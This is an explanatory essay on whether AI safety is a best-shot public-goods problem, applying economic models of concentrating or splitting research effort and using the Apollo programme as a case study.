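# Single best effort problems in AI safety: the Apollo analogy and whether one leading project decides the outcome

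## What is a single best effort problem?

The Apollo programme put people on the Moon in 1969. Gisler and Sornette (2008), in *Exuberant Innovations*, count it among the most costly projects the United States has undertaken in peacetime. Ten programmes, each with a tenth of Apollo's resources, might have landed nobody.

A single best effort problem is one whose outcome depends only on the most successful attempt. Economists also call it a best-shot problem. Landing people on the Moon is an example, because one programme's success is enough however many others fail, and several near misses do not add up to a landing. The idea comes from the economics of public goods, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have applied it to the safety of advanced AI systems since at least 2016. If making such systems safe is a single best effort problem, there may be a case for concentrating most of the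 effort in one project. If it is not, that policy could waste effort or leave the main danger unaddressed.

### Public goods and free riding

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much of it for others, and non-excludable, meaning that there is no practical way to keep out people who have not paid. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) uses these two properties to sort international goods into four kinds. A cross-border oil reserve is rival and excludable, so it is a private good. Ocean fish stocks are a common good, because anyone can fish them but each fish caught leaves fewer for others. Academic journals are a club good, because any number of people can read an article but the publisher can lock out those who have not paid. International public goods include a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low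 risk of world war.

Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. A country that gave nothing towards the eradication of smallpox is as free of smallpox today as the countries that paid. Each country therefore has a reason to hold back, and if enough of them do, the world gets too little of the good or none. A government can overcome this problem within its own country through taxes and regulation, but it is harder to overcome between countries. As the economist Scott Barrett writes in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), there is no world government to supply the good or enforce an agreement.

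Blomquist and colleagues see the same difficulty in AI safety. A company pays for its own safety measures, but much of the benefit goes to others, so companies and states may spend less on safety than would be best overall. However, "AI safety" covers several things, and some are closer to pure public goods than others. A low risk of an AI catastrophe is a pure public good. A method for making AI systems safer is non-rival, since any number of developers can use it, but a company that keeps the method secret makes it closer to a club good.

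### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists had traditionally assumed that the available amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed to two other rules of practical importance. If x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the contributions and X is the amount of the good that results, the three rules are:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Minimum (weakest link): X = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)
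- Maximum (best shot): X = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ)

In an aggregate effort problem, the outcome depends on the sum of all participants' efforts. In a weakest-link problem, it depends on the minimum, set by the least successful or least careful participant. In a single best effort problem, it depends on the maximum, set by the most successful participant.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper on computer systems, illustrates the rules with the defence of a city. The city's safety may depend on the combined work of everyone building a single wall, on the lowest stretch of a wall that varies in height, or on the highest of several walls. Varian adds that many systems mix these cases.

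As for when each rule applies, Hirshleifer associates the minimum with situations in which every participant holds a veto over the total, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. The maximum tends to apply when there is a single prize of overwhelming importance to the community and anyone's effort has a chance of securing it. (The rule also affects how much people give: Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be greatest under the maximum rule, and their experiments agreed.)

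If three projects put in 3, 5 and 9 units of effort, they produce 17 units of the good under the sum rule, 3 under the minimum rule and 9 under the maximum rule. Now suppose a donor can pay for one more unit of effort.

| Who gets the extra unit | Efforts | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3, 5, 9 | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| The smallest project | 4, 5, 9 | 18 | 4 | 9 |
| The middle project | 3, 6, 9 | 18 | 3 | 9 |
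| The largest project | 3, 5, 10 | 18 | 3 | 10 |

Under the sum rule, it doesn't matter which project gets the donor's money. Under the minimum rule, the money improves the outcome only if it goes to the smallest project, and under the maximum rule, only if it goes to the largest. The middle project would need more than four extra units to raise the maximum, and no gift to it alone could raise the minimum.

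How the projects divide a fixed amount of effort also matters. If the three projects split the 17 units evenly, each has 5⅔. The sum stays the same, the minimum nearly doubles, and the maximum falls by more than a third. If all the effort is merged into one project without losses, the maximum rises to 17. The minimum is then 0 if the other two projects continue with no effort, or 17 if they close, since only one project remains.

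Real problems can fall between Hirshleifer's minimum and maximum. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats these as the extreme cases of a wider range that includes "weaker link" and "better shot" situations. In a better-shot situation, the largest effort counts most, but the others still count. One such rule takes the square root of the sum of the squared efforts. For efforts of 3, 5 and 9, the result is about 10.7, and an extra unit adds roughly 0.85 if it goes to the largest project, 0.50 to the middle one and 0.32 to the smallest. Someone who thinks AI safety depends mostly on the best attempt probably has a rule like this in mind. It favours the largest project, but gives a much weaker reason than the maximum rule does to withhold resources from the others.

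### Barrett's five classes

Barrett applied this approach to relations between countries in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. He kept the three rules and added two classes of global public good that do not depend on the size of anyone's contribution: mutual restraint, which requires countries to refrain from something, and coordination, which requires them all to do the same thing. The table below follows Barrett's, as reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI.

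| Class | Supply depends on | Examples | Is an agreement hard to enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The single best effort, by one country or by several together | Asteroid defence, knowledge, peacekeeping, stopping an outbreak at its source, geoengineering | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, except when provision requires only coordination |
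| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Climate change mitigation, protection of the ozone layer | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, non-proliferation, bans on nuclear testing | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time, for oil tankers and for cars | No, though enough countries must take part |

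Asteroid defence is the clearest case of a single best effort. If one country builds a system that can divert an asteroid on course for Earth, everyone is safe, including people in countries that paid nothing, and a second system adds nothing once the first has worked. AI Impacts infers that somebody will probably provide this defence, since at least one country is likely to have the means and the incentive to do so. Anomaly (2009) is less confident in a review of the book *Why Cooperate?* that shares its title. Each capable country would gain more than the system costs, but its leaders would still rather another capable country paid, so without coordination the world may get too little asteroid defence.

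Small countries best show how aggregate effort goods differ from weakest-link goods. Anomaly observes that Monaco emits so little greenhouse gas that its refusal to cooperate would not matter much to the climate. But a single country that fails to eliminate polio can prevent global eradication.

The word "single" in Barrett's label refers to the attempt, not to the number of countries behind it. A coalition can make the best effort, and according to Barrett's table, countries often still have to agree on what to do and who should pay. So even a pure single best effort problem does not by itself favour a national project over an international one.

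Some goods may not belong in the framework at all. Anomaly faults Barrett for stretching it to international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, where people disagree about whether the outcome is good. Barrett also lists geoengineering alongside asteroid defence, but it is a less clear case. Everyone wants an asteroid to miss, whereas one country could use geoengineering to change the climate for all the others whether they liked it or not.

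### How the idea reached AI

Much of the writing that applies these classes to AI is about systems that do not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Artificial superintelligence would far surpass people. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds the most capable AI systems of its time.

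The AI Impacts article that reproduced Barrett's table treated "friendly AI", meaning safe superintelligence that serves all of humanity, as a global public good with several parts. The technical part consists of the value-loading problem (how to give a system the right values) and the control problem (how to control a system more capable than its makers). The article argued that "in isolation" these challenges form a single best effort good, similar to asteroid defence or geoengineering. It classed the sharing of benefits as mutual restraint, because a government that controlled a superintelligence might try to keep the gains for its own country or political allies, and protection against this depends on governments holding back.

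The words "in isolation" matter because the article expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the technical problems only if they were not racing one another. It thought a race quite likely, because each country would fear the strategic advantage a rival might gain. Developers in a race may put speed ahead of safety. The whole analysis also assumes that governments drive the development of superintelligence, which the article distinguished from the industry-led development of its day. Companies still lead the field. The classification is best read as a somewhat plausible analogy, since the article compares the technical problems to asteroid defence without examining how alignment research works or whether one team could finish it.

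De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, reviewed a literature that was by then sizable but scattered. They define collective action as the actions of two or more agents that in some way combine to achieve a result, which covers all of Hirshleifer's rules. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) lists the features that make collective action easier or harder: whether individuals' interests match those of the group, whether the goods are excludable or rival, and how far the result depends on a single actor or on some combination of actors.

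The review thus treats some AI problems as more dependent on a single actor than others. The examples in de Neufville's summary are mostly problems that need many actors. He says that AI needs collective action to reach agreement on rules and standards, to produce systems that are broadly beneficial and not just profitable for their developers, and to avoid competition that makes AI unsafe. One project cannot create an agreement or end a race on its own, however much effort it makes.

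### Three claims about one project

Someone who compares AI safety to the Moon landing may mean that one project can find the solution, that effort should go into one project, or that the safety of the leading project determines the outcome for everyone. People often conflate these claims, but they need different evidence, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

If one team works out how to align very capable systems, nobody else has to discover the method again. This is roughly what AI Impacts had in mind when it put the technical side of the problem in the same class as asteroid defence. The solution would be a piece of knowledge, and Barrett lists knowledge among his examples of single best effort problems. For everyone to benefit, however, the team has to share the method and other developers have to use it. Unlike diverting an asteroid, which protects every country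 at once, a method of alignment protects people only from the systems whose developers apply it.

Whether money and people should go to a single project depends on how the model treats chance. Varian reports, as one of Hirshleifer's main results, that efficient provision under the maximum rule generally involves contributions only from those who can contribute at the lowest cost. With two projects, Varian writes the probability of success as P(max(x₁, x₂)), which depends only on the larger effort, so adding a second project of the same size as the first doesn't change the probability. But if the two projects try different ideas and each has an independent, even chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is three in four. For example, a government that needs only one laboratory to develop a vaccine may still be wise to fund several, because it does not know which will succeed.

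The Apollo example also assumes that a programme with a tenth of the resources gets nowhere, when it might instead succeed later or achieve something more modest. The maximum rule doesn't include this assumption. Concentrating effort can make sense even when the sum of efforts is what counts. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) argues for an international "Safety Project" that would pool AI safety research, for reasons that don't depend on only the best attempt mattering: greater scale and better coordination, access to exceptional computing power, engineers and AI models, and a faster flow of information among researchers.

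The claim that the leading project's safety determines the outcome for everyone is about power. AI Impacts raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid growth in AI abilities, after which the first superintelligence or the people who control it might be able to shape the world as they prefer. The safety of that one system would then matter more than the safety of all the rest. But "leading" here means most capable, whereas the best shot in Hirshleifer's sense is the attempt that contributes most to the good being supplied, which here is safety. These may be different projects. Suppose the numbers 3, 5 and 9 now measure how safe three developers have made their systems, and the developer at 3 reaches superintelligence first. If the first system decides everything, the world gets a safety level of 3, even though another laboratory has a method that would achieve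 9.

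## When does dividing effort among several projects cause failure?

Even when only the best attempt counts, a second project can be worth funding because it may succeed where the first fails. But each extra project leaves less money and fewer people for the others. Dividing the effort does harm when making the projects smaller reduces the chance that at least one succeeds by more than having several attempts increases it, and a simple model shows when that happens.

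### The splitting model

Let p(x) be a project's chance of success if it receives effort x. Suppose a funder splits a budget B equally among n projects, so that each receives B/n. Suppose also that the projects are independent, meaning that the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. Each project fails with probability 1 − p(B/n), and all of them fail with that probability multiplied by itself n times. So:

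Chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p(B/n))ⁿ

It is hard to see the best n from this formula, because a larger n means more chances but a smaller p(B/n). Logarithms make the comparison easier. Define:

h(x) = −ln(1 − p(x))

This quantity is 0 for a project with no chance and grows without limit as success approaches certainty. A project of size x fails with probability e^(−h(x)), so n such projects all fail with probability e^(−n·h(x)). Since n = B/x, the chance that everybody fails is:

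e^(−B·h(x)/x)

The budget B is fixed, so this chance is smallest when h(x)/x is largest. The best project size is therefore the one with the most h per unit of effort, and the funder should pay for as many projects of that size as the budget allows. (If the budget doesn't divide exactly, the funder has to compare the whole numbers of projects on either side.)

The values of h for independent projects add up. In that sense, independence makes a single best effort problem more like an aggregate effort problem. Only one project needs to succeed, but every project with its own chance of success reduces the chance that all of them fail, even if it is not the largest.

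The table applies the rule to four invented cases.

| Case | Budget | Projects | Chance for each | h(x)/x, per 100 units | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 60 | 100 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| | 100 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of 60, larger budget | 200 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| | 200 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.37 | 0.94 |
| Diminishing returns | 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
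| | 100 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Increasing returns | 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| | 100 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

### Effort thresholds

An effort threshold is the least effort a single project needs to have any real chance of success. The Apollo example assumes a high threshold. In the first case in the table, a project with at least 60 units of effort has a 0.6 chance of success. If the budget is 100 units, a single project reaches the threshold, but neither of two projects with 50 units each does, so dividing the budget reduces the chance of success from 0.6 to zero.

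With a budget of 200 and the same threshold, dividing the effort becomes the better choice. Three projects with about 67 units each would all clear the threshold, giving a 0.94 chance (1 − 0.4³) that at least one succeeds. A single project with all 200 units would still have only a 0.6 chance, because effort beyond the threshold adds nothing in this example. Adding a fourth project would leave each with 50 units, below the threshold, and reduce the chance of success to zero. A threshold therefore decisively favors a single project only when the whole budget is less than twice the threshold.

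Funders rarely know the threshold, which makes dividing effort riskier than it looks. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, and a project above it again has a 0.6 chance of success. A funder with 200 units who plans on the average threshold, 50, would pay for four projects and expect a 0.97 chance that at least one succeeds. The true chance is 0.49, because half the time all four projects are too small. Three projects give 0.62. Two projects of 100 units are sure to clear the threshold and give 0.84, so the funder in this example does best with fewer, larger projects than it would choose by planning on the average.

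### Returns to effort

In many problems, the chance of success rises gradually with effort rather than jumping at a threshold. The table's third case has diminishing returns. The first 50 units raise a project's chance of success to 0.35 and the next 50 add only 0.15, and two projects do better than one. The fourth case has increasing returns, with the first 50 units adding 0.2 and the next 50 adding 0.3, and one project does better.

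Diminishing returns, in the everyday sense that the first half of the effort achieves more than the second, are not quite enough to justify division. If a full-sized project has a 0.5 chance of success, two half-sized projects need about 0.29 each to match it, rather than 0.25, because sometimes both succeed and the second success adds nothing. If each has a 0.27 chance, returns are diminishing, since the second half of the effort adds only 0.23 to a single project's chance, but the two projects together have only a 0.47 chance.

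The better the odds of a well-funded single project, the harder it is to justify breaking it up. To match one project with a 50% chance of success, ten projects with a tenth of the effort would each need a chance of about 7%. To match one with a 90% chance, they would each need about 21%.

### Projects that fail together

All these figures assume that the projects succeed or fail independently, which is often the weakest part of the calculation. If the two projects with a 0.35 chance each always succeed or fail together, splitting effort gives a 0.35 chance of success, below the 0.5 for a single project. This can happen when both projects use the same method or rely on the same mistaken assumption. Varian's formula for the maximum rule in effect assumes that two equal projects always succeed or fail together.

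Most cases are likely to lie somewhere in between. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, set out the possible outcomes for two projects that can each succeed or fail. If both have the same chance p and the correlation between them is ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always agree), their figures imply:

Chance that at least one succeeds = 2p − p² − ρp(1 − p)

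The next table uses this formula. Its last column gives the chance of success each half-sized project would need for the pair to match a single project with a 0.5 chance.

| Correlation | Two projects with a 0.35 chance each | Chance each would need to match 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The projects' chances of success can also be negatively correlated. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that basic research sometimes has only one right path, and nobody knows beforehand which it is. A project on one path then succeeds only if projects on other paths fail. If two projects each have a 0.35 chance of success and cannot both succeed, the chance that one of them does is 0.70. Dividing effort helps most in this case, provided the projects actually take different paths.

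Rivals may choose projects that are too similar. In Dasgupta and Maskin's main model, two competing research units choose from a range of projects. More similar projects have more correlated results, and more unusual approaches cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the winner takes the whole reward. When one unit chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if that unit fails. Society gains from this insurance but the unit that provides it does not, so both units choose projects that are more similar than is best for society.

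The result also holds when the winner doesn't take everything, as long as each unit would rather succeed alone than alongside its rival. Dasgupta and Maskin call the conclusion tentative, and their model has only two symmetrical competitors. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that ten competing laboratories amount to ten independent attempts.

A merger does not necessarily help. *The road not taken*, another theoretical study of competing firms, finds that a merger reduces duplicated research but also reduces the variety of projects that firms develop. It also finds that more intense competition increases variety and reduces duplication. Both models concern firms that seek profit, so they are only indirect evidence about safety researchers, who may care a good deal whether anyone succeeds.

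The calculation depends on the number of different approaches, which may differ from the number of organisations because one large project can pursue several approaches at once. This may be the best arrangement if the threshold comes from something the approaches can share, such as computing equipment or a team of engineers. But if each approach needs its own 60 units, combining them in one project does not remove the threshold. Teams with the same managers may also make the same mistakes.

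### When quality matters

Success is not always a matter of yes or no. Several teams may all produce something usable, with society adopting the best of it. Suppose that the quality of each team's result is a random draw from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the draws are independent. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral from which one can calculate the average quality of the best result. For n teams, measured in standard deviations above the mean, it is:

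n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. The integral runs over all values of x. The factor n is there because any of the n draws may be the best, and Φ(x) is raised to the power n − 1 because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below the best one.

The expected best of two draws is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. For four draws it is 1.03, and for ten it is 1.54. The gains shrink quite quickly, with the second draw adding more than the fifth through tenth combined.

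A funder can use these numbers to calculate how much average quality to give up in return for more attempts. The acceptable loss is larger when results vary more. If a full-sized project scores 100 on average and the standard deviation is 10, four quarter-sized projects that average 92 have an expected best of about 102. If they average 85, their expected best is about 95, so the single project is better. With a standard deviation of 2, even an average of 92 would be much too low to justify dividing the effort.

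Correlation between projects also weakens the case for dividing effort. If every pair of draws has correlation ρ, the expected advantage of the best draw over the mean is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the advantage from four draws falls from 1.03 to 0.73 standard deviations.

Project results may also not follow a bell curve. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of total profits in the samples studied. When a few results are far better than the rest, the gains from further attempts shrink more slowly than the figures for a normal distribution suggest. Profit is a poor measure of safety, so it is unclear how far this pattern applies to AI safety.

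### Duplication, secrecy and shared results

Some duplication wastes effort. Suppose every project must spend 20 units of effort on the same groundwork, such as building tools, before it can start on the problem itself. One project with 100 units would have 80 left, while two projects with 50 units each would have 60 left between them. If the single project had a 0.5 chance of success and division did no other harm, the two projects together would have a chance of about 0.41. Five projects with 20 units each would have nothing left after the groundwork.

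Martyn (1964), in *Unintentional duplication of research*, surveyed 647 scientists in industry, universities and government about information they had found in the literature too late. An earlier estimate had put the rate of duplication at about 10%, and Martyn's results suggested it was more than twice that. The survey predates modern search tools, so its figure is mostly of historical interest.

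Other duplication is useful, because a second team may succeed where the first failed. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* says in its abstract that uncertainty can justify some duplication, but that competition may lead to too much of it.

Secrecy tends to increase wasteful duplication. Teams that hide their failures from one another will probably explore some of the same dead ends, and teams that hide their tools will each have to build the same ones. Successes are harder to hide. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor which estimates that, by the end of 1947, perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible.

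Sharing results can rescue projects that would be too small on their own. With the earlier budget of 100 and threshold of 60, two projects of 50 units each fall short. If each can use a fifth of the other's work, each has the equivalent of 60 units and meets the threshold. The chance that at least one succeeds then rises from 0 to 0.84 if their outcomes remain independent. Sharing will probably make the projects more alike, but even if they always succeed or fail together, the chance is 0.6, the same as for a single project. So in this example, two projects that share enough are at least as good as one.

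It is difficult for projects to share findings without all adopting the same ideas. *Parallel Experimentation* describes a scheme in which several experiments pursue a common goal at the same time in "semi-isolation", with regular comparisons between them. Ellerman (2012) adds that discoveries should pass between experiments wherever possible, so that the whole group improves. This sharing limits waste while the isolation preserves variety.

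### Competing first and combining later

In the splitting model, the funder chooses the number of projects once, at the start. Real funders can often begin with several projects and concentrate resources later, when they know more. The economics of parallel research is largely about this option. Parallel paths are several approaches to one goal pursued at the same time, in separate projects or within one.

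Much of the early work came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied development policy for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) modelled the use of parallel projects in the early, cheaper stages of a programme. The case for them seemed clearest when the technical advance was large, when the best approach was quite uncertain, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system.

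In a 1961 article, Nelson illustrated the argument with a new fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer reproduces. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 0.4 chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force tests one or more prototypes and then develops only one, choosing a good design if it has found one.

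The table gives the expected results. Scherer reports the cost and time for one and two prototypes, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs a further $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
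| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

In Nelson's example, two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often lets the air force avoid an expensive design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three are best. But the air force gives every prototype its full $10 million, then puts all the money for development, the most expensive stage, into a single design. Nelson's argument is therefore compatible with a high effort threshold for the final system, provided that a cheap test can show which approach to fund.

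Scherer mainly objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. The air force could build one prototype and build another only if the first disappointed. With up to three attempts, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, below that of any parallel strategy, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Parallel projects save time, so people who have plenty of it may not need them.

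In a separate calculation, Scherer considered projects that each have a 1% chance of success, where a success brings annual benefits worth 25 times the cost of one project. If all the projects must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, and the chance of at least one success is 0.66. If they can run over two years, the most profitable plan has 174 projects, with the later ones going ahead only if the earlier ones fail, and the chance rises to 0.83. Spreading them over three or four years adds relatively little profit. Scherer also found that running more projects in parallel is worthwhile when success is more valuable and when each project is less likely to work.

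Whether to divide effort depends on when the funder can learn which approach is better. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, imagines a device that costs $100 million to develop. If the only way to improve the first estimates is to spend the whole $100 million, the funder may as well commit to the approach that looks best, though one who could afford it might develop two as insurance. If modest early spending can reduce the uncertainty, it may be better to keep both approaches open, even though one looks worse at first.

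Klein's evidence, drawn from about fifty case studies of military research and development, favours caution about early commitments. Of six fighter projects that Klein describes, four ended up with different engines from those originally planned, and only one kept both its planned technology and role. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* similarly advises project managers that they may continue with two or more approaches until the best one becomes clear, since it is hard to choose early.

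*Fostering collaboration* (Deb, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski, 2025) models when teams should stop competing. A manager has two teams and a fixed deadline. Each team has its own project and wants the manager to choose it. At every moment, each team can work on its own project or help with the other one. A project's value rises with the total effort put into it, but also fluctuates at random. At the deadline the manager picks one project, and the other is worth nothing.

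If the teams had no interests of their own, both would always work on whichever project was ahead. But if they are rivals and expect the manager to choose the leading project at the deadline, each works only on its own project, and half the effort goes into a project that nobody will use.

The manager's best policy is to announce how large a lead will end the competition. The teams compete until one project is ahead by that margin, and then both teams work on that project until the deadline. The required lead shrinks to zero as the deadline approaches because the weaker project has less time to recover. Competition comes first because the manager has the most to learn early on about which project to back.

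Under this policy the teams always start collaborating before the deadline, and on a long project they spend most of their time collaborating. The manager may still pick the wrong project, and the loss can be very large, but the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the time available grows.

The model leaves out some features that matter for research. Its random changes happen whether or not anyone is working on a project, so the manager can learn about a neglected approach without putting effort into it. In many fields the manager would learn nothing about an approach that nobody works on, which would be a reason to continue both projects for longer. The model also assumes that twice the effort adds twice as much to a project's expected progress, with no minimum effort required. If each team were too small to make any progress alone, the competitive phase would achieve little. Finally,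 the model requires a manager who is in charge of both teams, or can at least make a binding promise to them, and two independent companies or rival states have no such manager.

### What one would have to know

To decide whether a particular problem calls for one project or several, one would need at least rough estimates of the following:

- **The chance of success at each size.** To compare one project with two, it is enough to know the chance at the full budget and at half of it.
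- **The effort threshold relative to the whole budget.** A high threshold is compatible with several projects if the budget is several times higher. The uncertainty about the threshold matters as well as the best guess.
- **The correlation between projects.** This depends on whether the teams use different methods, and on whether they share an assumption that might be false.
- **Duplication and sharing.** One has to know how much effort each project would spend on the same groundwork, and how much of its work the others could use.
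- **The variation in quality.** If all competent teams would produce similar results, extra attempts add little.
- **The timing of evidence and the cost of delay.** Cheap early tests favour several projects followed by concentration, while plenty of time favours trying approaches one after another.
- **The effect on the budget itself.** The model assumes that B stays the same, but people who leave a closed project may not join the surviving one. Competition may also attract money that a single project would not. Dasgupta and Maskin found that rivals can spend more than is efficient, so a merged project might have less than the sum of the old budgets.

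Small errors in these estimates can change the answer. In the example where a full-sized project has a 0.5 chance of success and a half-sized one has 0.35, two half-sized projects are better than one full-sized project only if the correlation between their outcomes is below about 0.34.

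## What do the moon landing and other large projects show?

Funders can rarely estimate thresholds and correlations accurately before a project starts, but they can look at how governments concentrated or divided their efforts in past projects, and what happened afterwards. The most useful comparisons are Apollo, the competing Soviet programme, the Manhattan Project (which built the first atomic bombs) and Operation Warp Speed (the American COVID-19 vaccine programme).

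### Apollo's goal and resources

On 25 May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. NASA, the civilian space agency given the job, had by then put one astronaut into space, on a fifteen-minute flight that did not reach orbit. Hansen (1995) describes in *Enchanted Rendezvous* how Robert Gilruth, who led NASA's human spaceflight group, heard the speech on an aeroplane's radio and was aghast.

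It was unusually easy to tell whether NASA had reached this goal, because astronauts would either return from the Moon by the end of 1969 or not. Apollo's official aims were wider. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) lists five, including pre-eminence in space and the scientific exploration of the Moon, which are much harder to judge. But the landing took priority, and the deadline caused some tension with people at NASA who wanted more science from the missions.

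The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* uses NASA's budget documents to put Apollo's cost at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. That includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. The Congressional Research Service cites a lower NASA total of $19.4 billion, probably because that total leaves out most of these indirect costs.

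Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending in 1966, the peak year. Higher percentages usually refer to all of NASA. For example, American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts NASA at 5.3% of the federal budget in 1965. NASA's staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, while contractor employees rose from 36,500 to 376,700 in 1965.

NASA's administrator, James Webb, also planned for cuts. He raised the early cost estimates as far as he could so that NASA could still finish Apollo if Congress gave it less than it asked for, as Congress did in the second half of the 1960s. Apollo's success therefore does not show that a somewhat smaller budget would not have been enough.

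### Could ten smaller programmes have done it?

NASA's spending on Apollo allows a rough test of the claim that ten programmes, each with a tenth of Apollo's resources, might have landed nobody on the Moon. Each would have had about $2.6 billion. NASA spent $6.6 billion on the Saturn V rocket alone, so none of the ten could have paid for it.

If Apollo's money had been split equally between two programmes, each would have had $12.9 billion. The Saturn V, the command and service module (which carried the crew to lunar orbit and back) and the lunar module (which took two of them to the surface) together cost $12.8 billion, which would have left each programme almost nothing for ground facilities or flight operations. That figure covers the hardware for all the Apollo flights, including six landings, so a programme aiming for one landing would have needed less. Still, the effort threshold for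 landing people with 1960s technology was probably a large fraction of what the United States spent.

Later attempts to return to the Moon offer weaker evidence. In a 2019 column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh recounts that President George W. Bush directed NASA in 2004 to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. Five years later, a review found that the programme was so underfunded, over budget and late that it could not be saved. Like Apollo, it had one agency and a clear destination, but it lacked Apollo's funding.

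Haigh also describes a $30 million prize for the first private landing of a robot on the Moon. It expired unclaimed after 11 years. Two private companies, Intuitive Machines and Firefly Aerospace, have since landed robots there, in 2024 and 2025, with NASA as a customer. Small projects did eventually succeed, but more than half a century after Apollo began, and landing a robot is much easier than landing people and bringing them home.

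### Three flight plans and one rocket

Contractors did most of the work on Apollo. During the 1960s, NASA spent between 80% and 90% of its budget on contracts. More than 250 subcontractors supplied parts for the Saturn rockets, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. However, these companies mostly made different parts of the same machine, so having many of them gave NASA little protection against a mistake in the overall design.

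The real competition between approaches came earlier, over how to fly to the Moon. As The Planetary Society's *John Houbolt and the Lunar Orbit Rendezvous* explains, NASA considered three plans:

- **Direct ascent:** one huge rocket would send a fully fuelled spacecraft to the lunar surface, and part of it would fly home.
- **Earth orbit rendezvous:** several smaller launches would carry up the pieces of a large spacecraft, which would come together in Earth orbit before leaving for the Moon.
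- **Lunar orbit rendezvous:** a single launch would send the spacecraft into orbit around the Moon, and only a small lander would go down and come back up to it.

The third plan saved weight but seemed dangerous. In early 1960, William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated that leaving the fuel and equipment for the return journey in lunar orbit could cut a mission's total weight by half or more. But if the lander failed to meet the main spacecraft, its crew would be stranded a quarter of a million miles from Earth, and nobody had yet joined two spacecraft even in Earth orbit.

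NASA initially favoured direct ascent. Hansen gives John Houbolt, another Langley engineer, much of the credit for changing that. Houbolt campaigned for lunar orbit rendezvous through 1961 and 1962, partly by writing directly to one of NASA's most senior officials, and the agency adopted the plan in 1962. Direct ascent would have needed a larger rocket than the Saturn V, so a programme committed to it from the start might well have missed the deadline.

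The idea also had several independent sources. On the morning that Michael first showed colleagues his rough calculations, a team from the aerospace company Vought arrived at Langley with much the same plan. A Russian rocket theorist had described the principle in 1916 and a British scientist in 1948, but the Langley engineers apparently knew of neither. This duplication took few resources and made it more likely that somebody would propose the plan in time.

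NASA thus compared several approaches on paper and put almost all its resources into one before the most expensive stage began. This is close to what Nelson recommended for aircraft, except that NASA based its choice on calculations rather than prototypes.

### Why Apollo was not a Silicon Valley moonshot

Technology companies now use "moonshot" for almost any ambitious project. Haigh objects that their methods are the exact opposite of Apollo's. His main example is X, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. X's head, Astro Teller, has the title "Captain of Moonshots". X builds cheap prototypes, looks early for reasons a project might fail, and closes those that disappoint. It gave up on a cargo airship because the first one would have cost $200 million.

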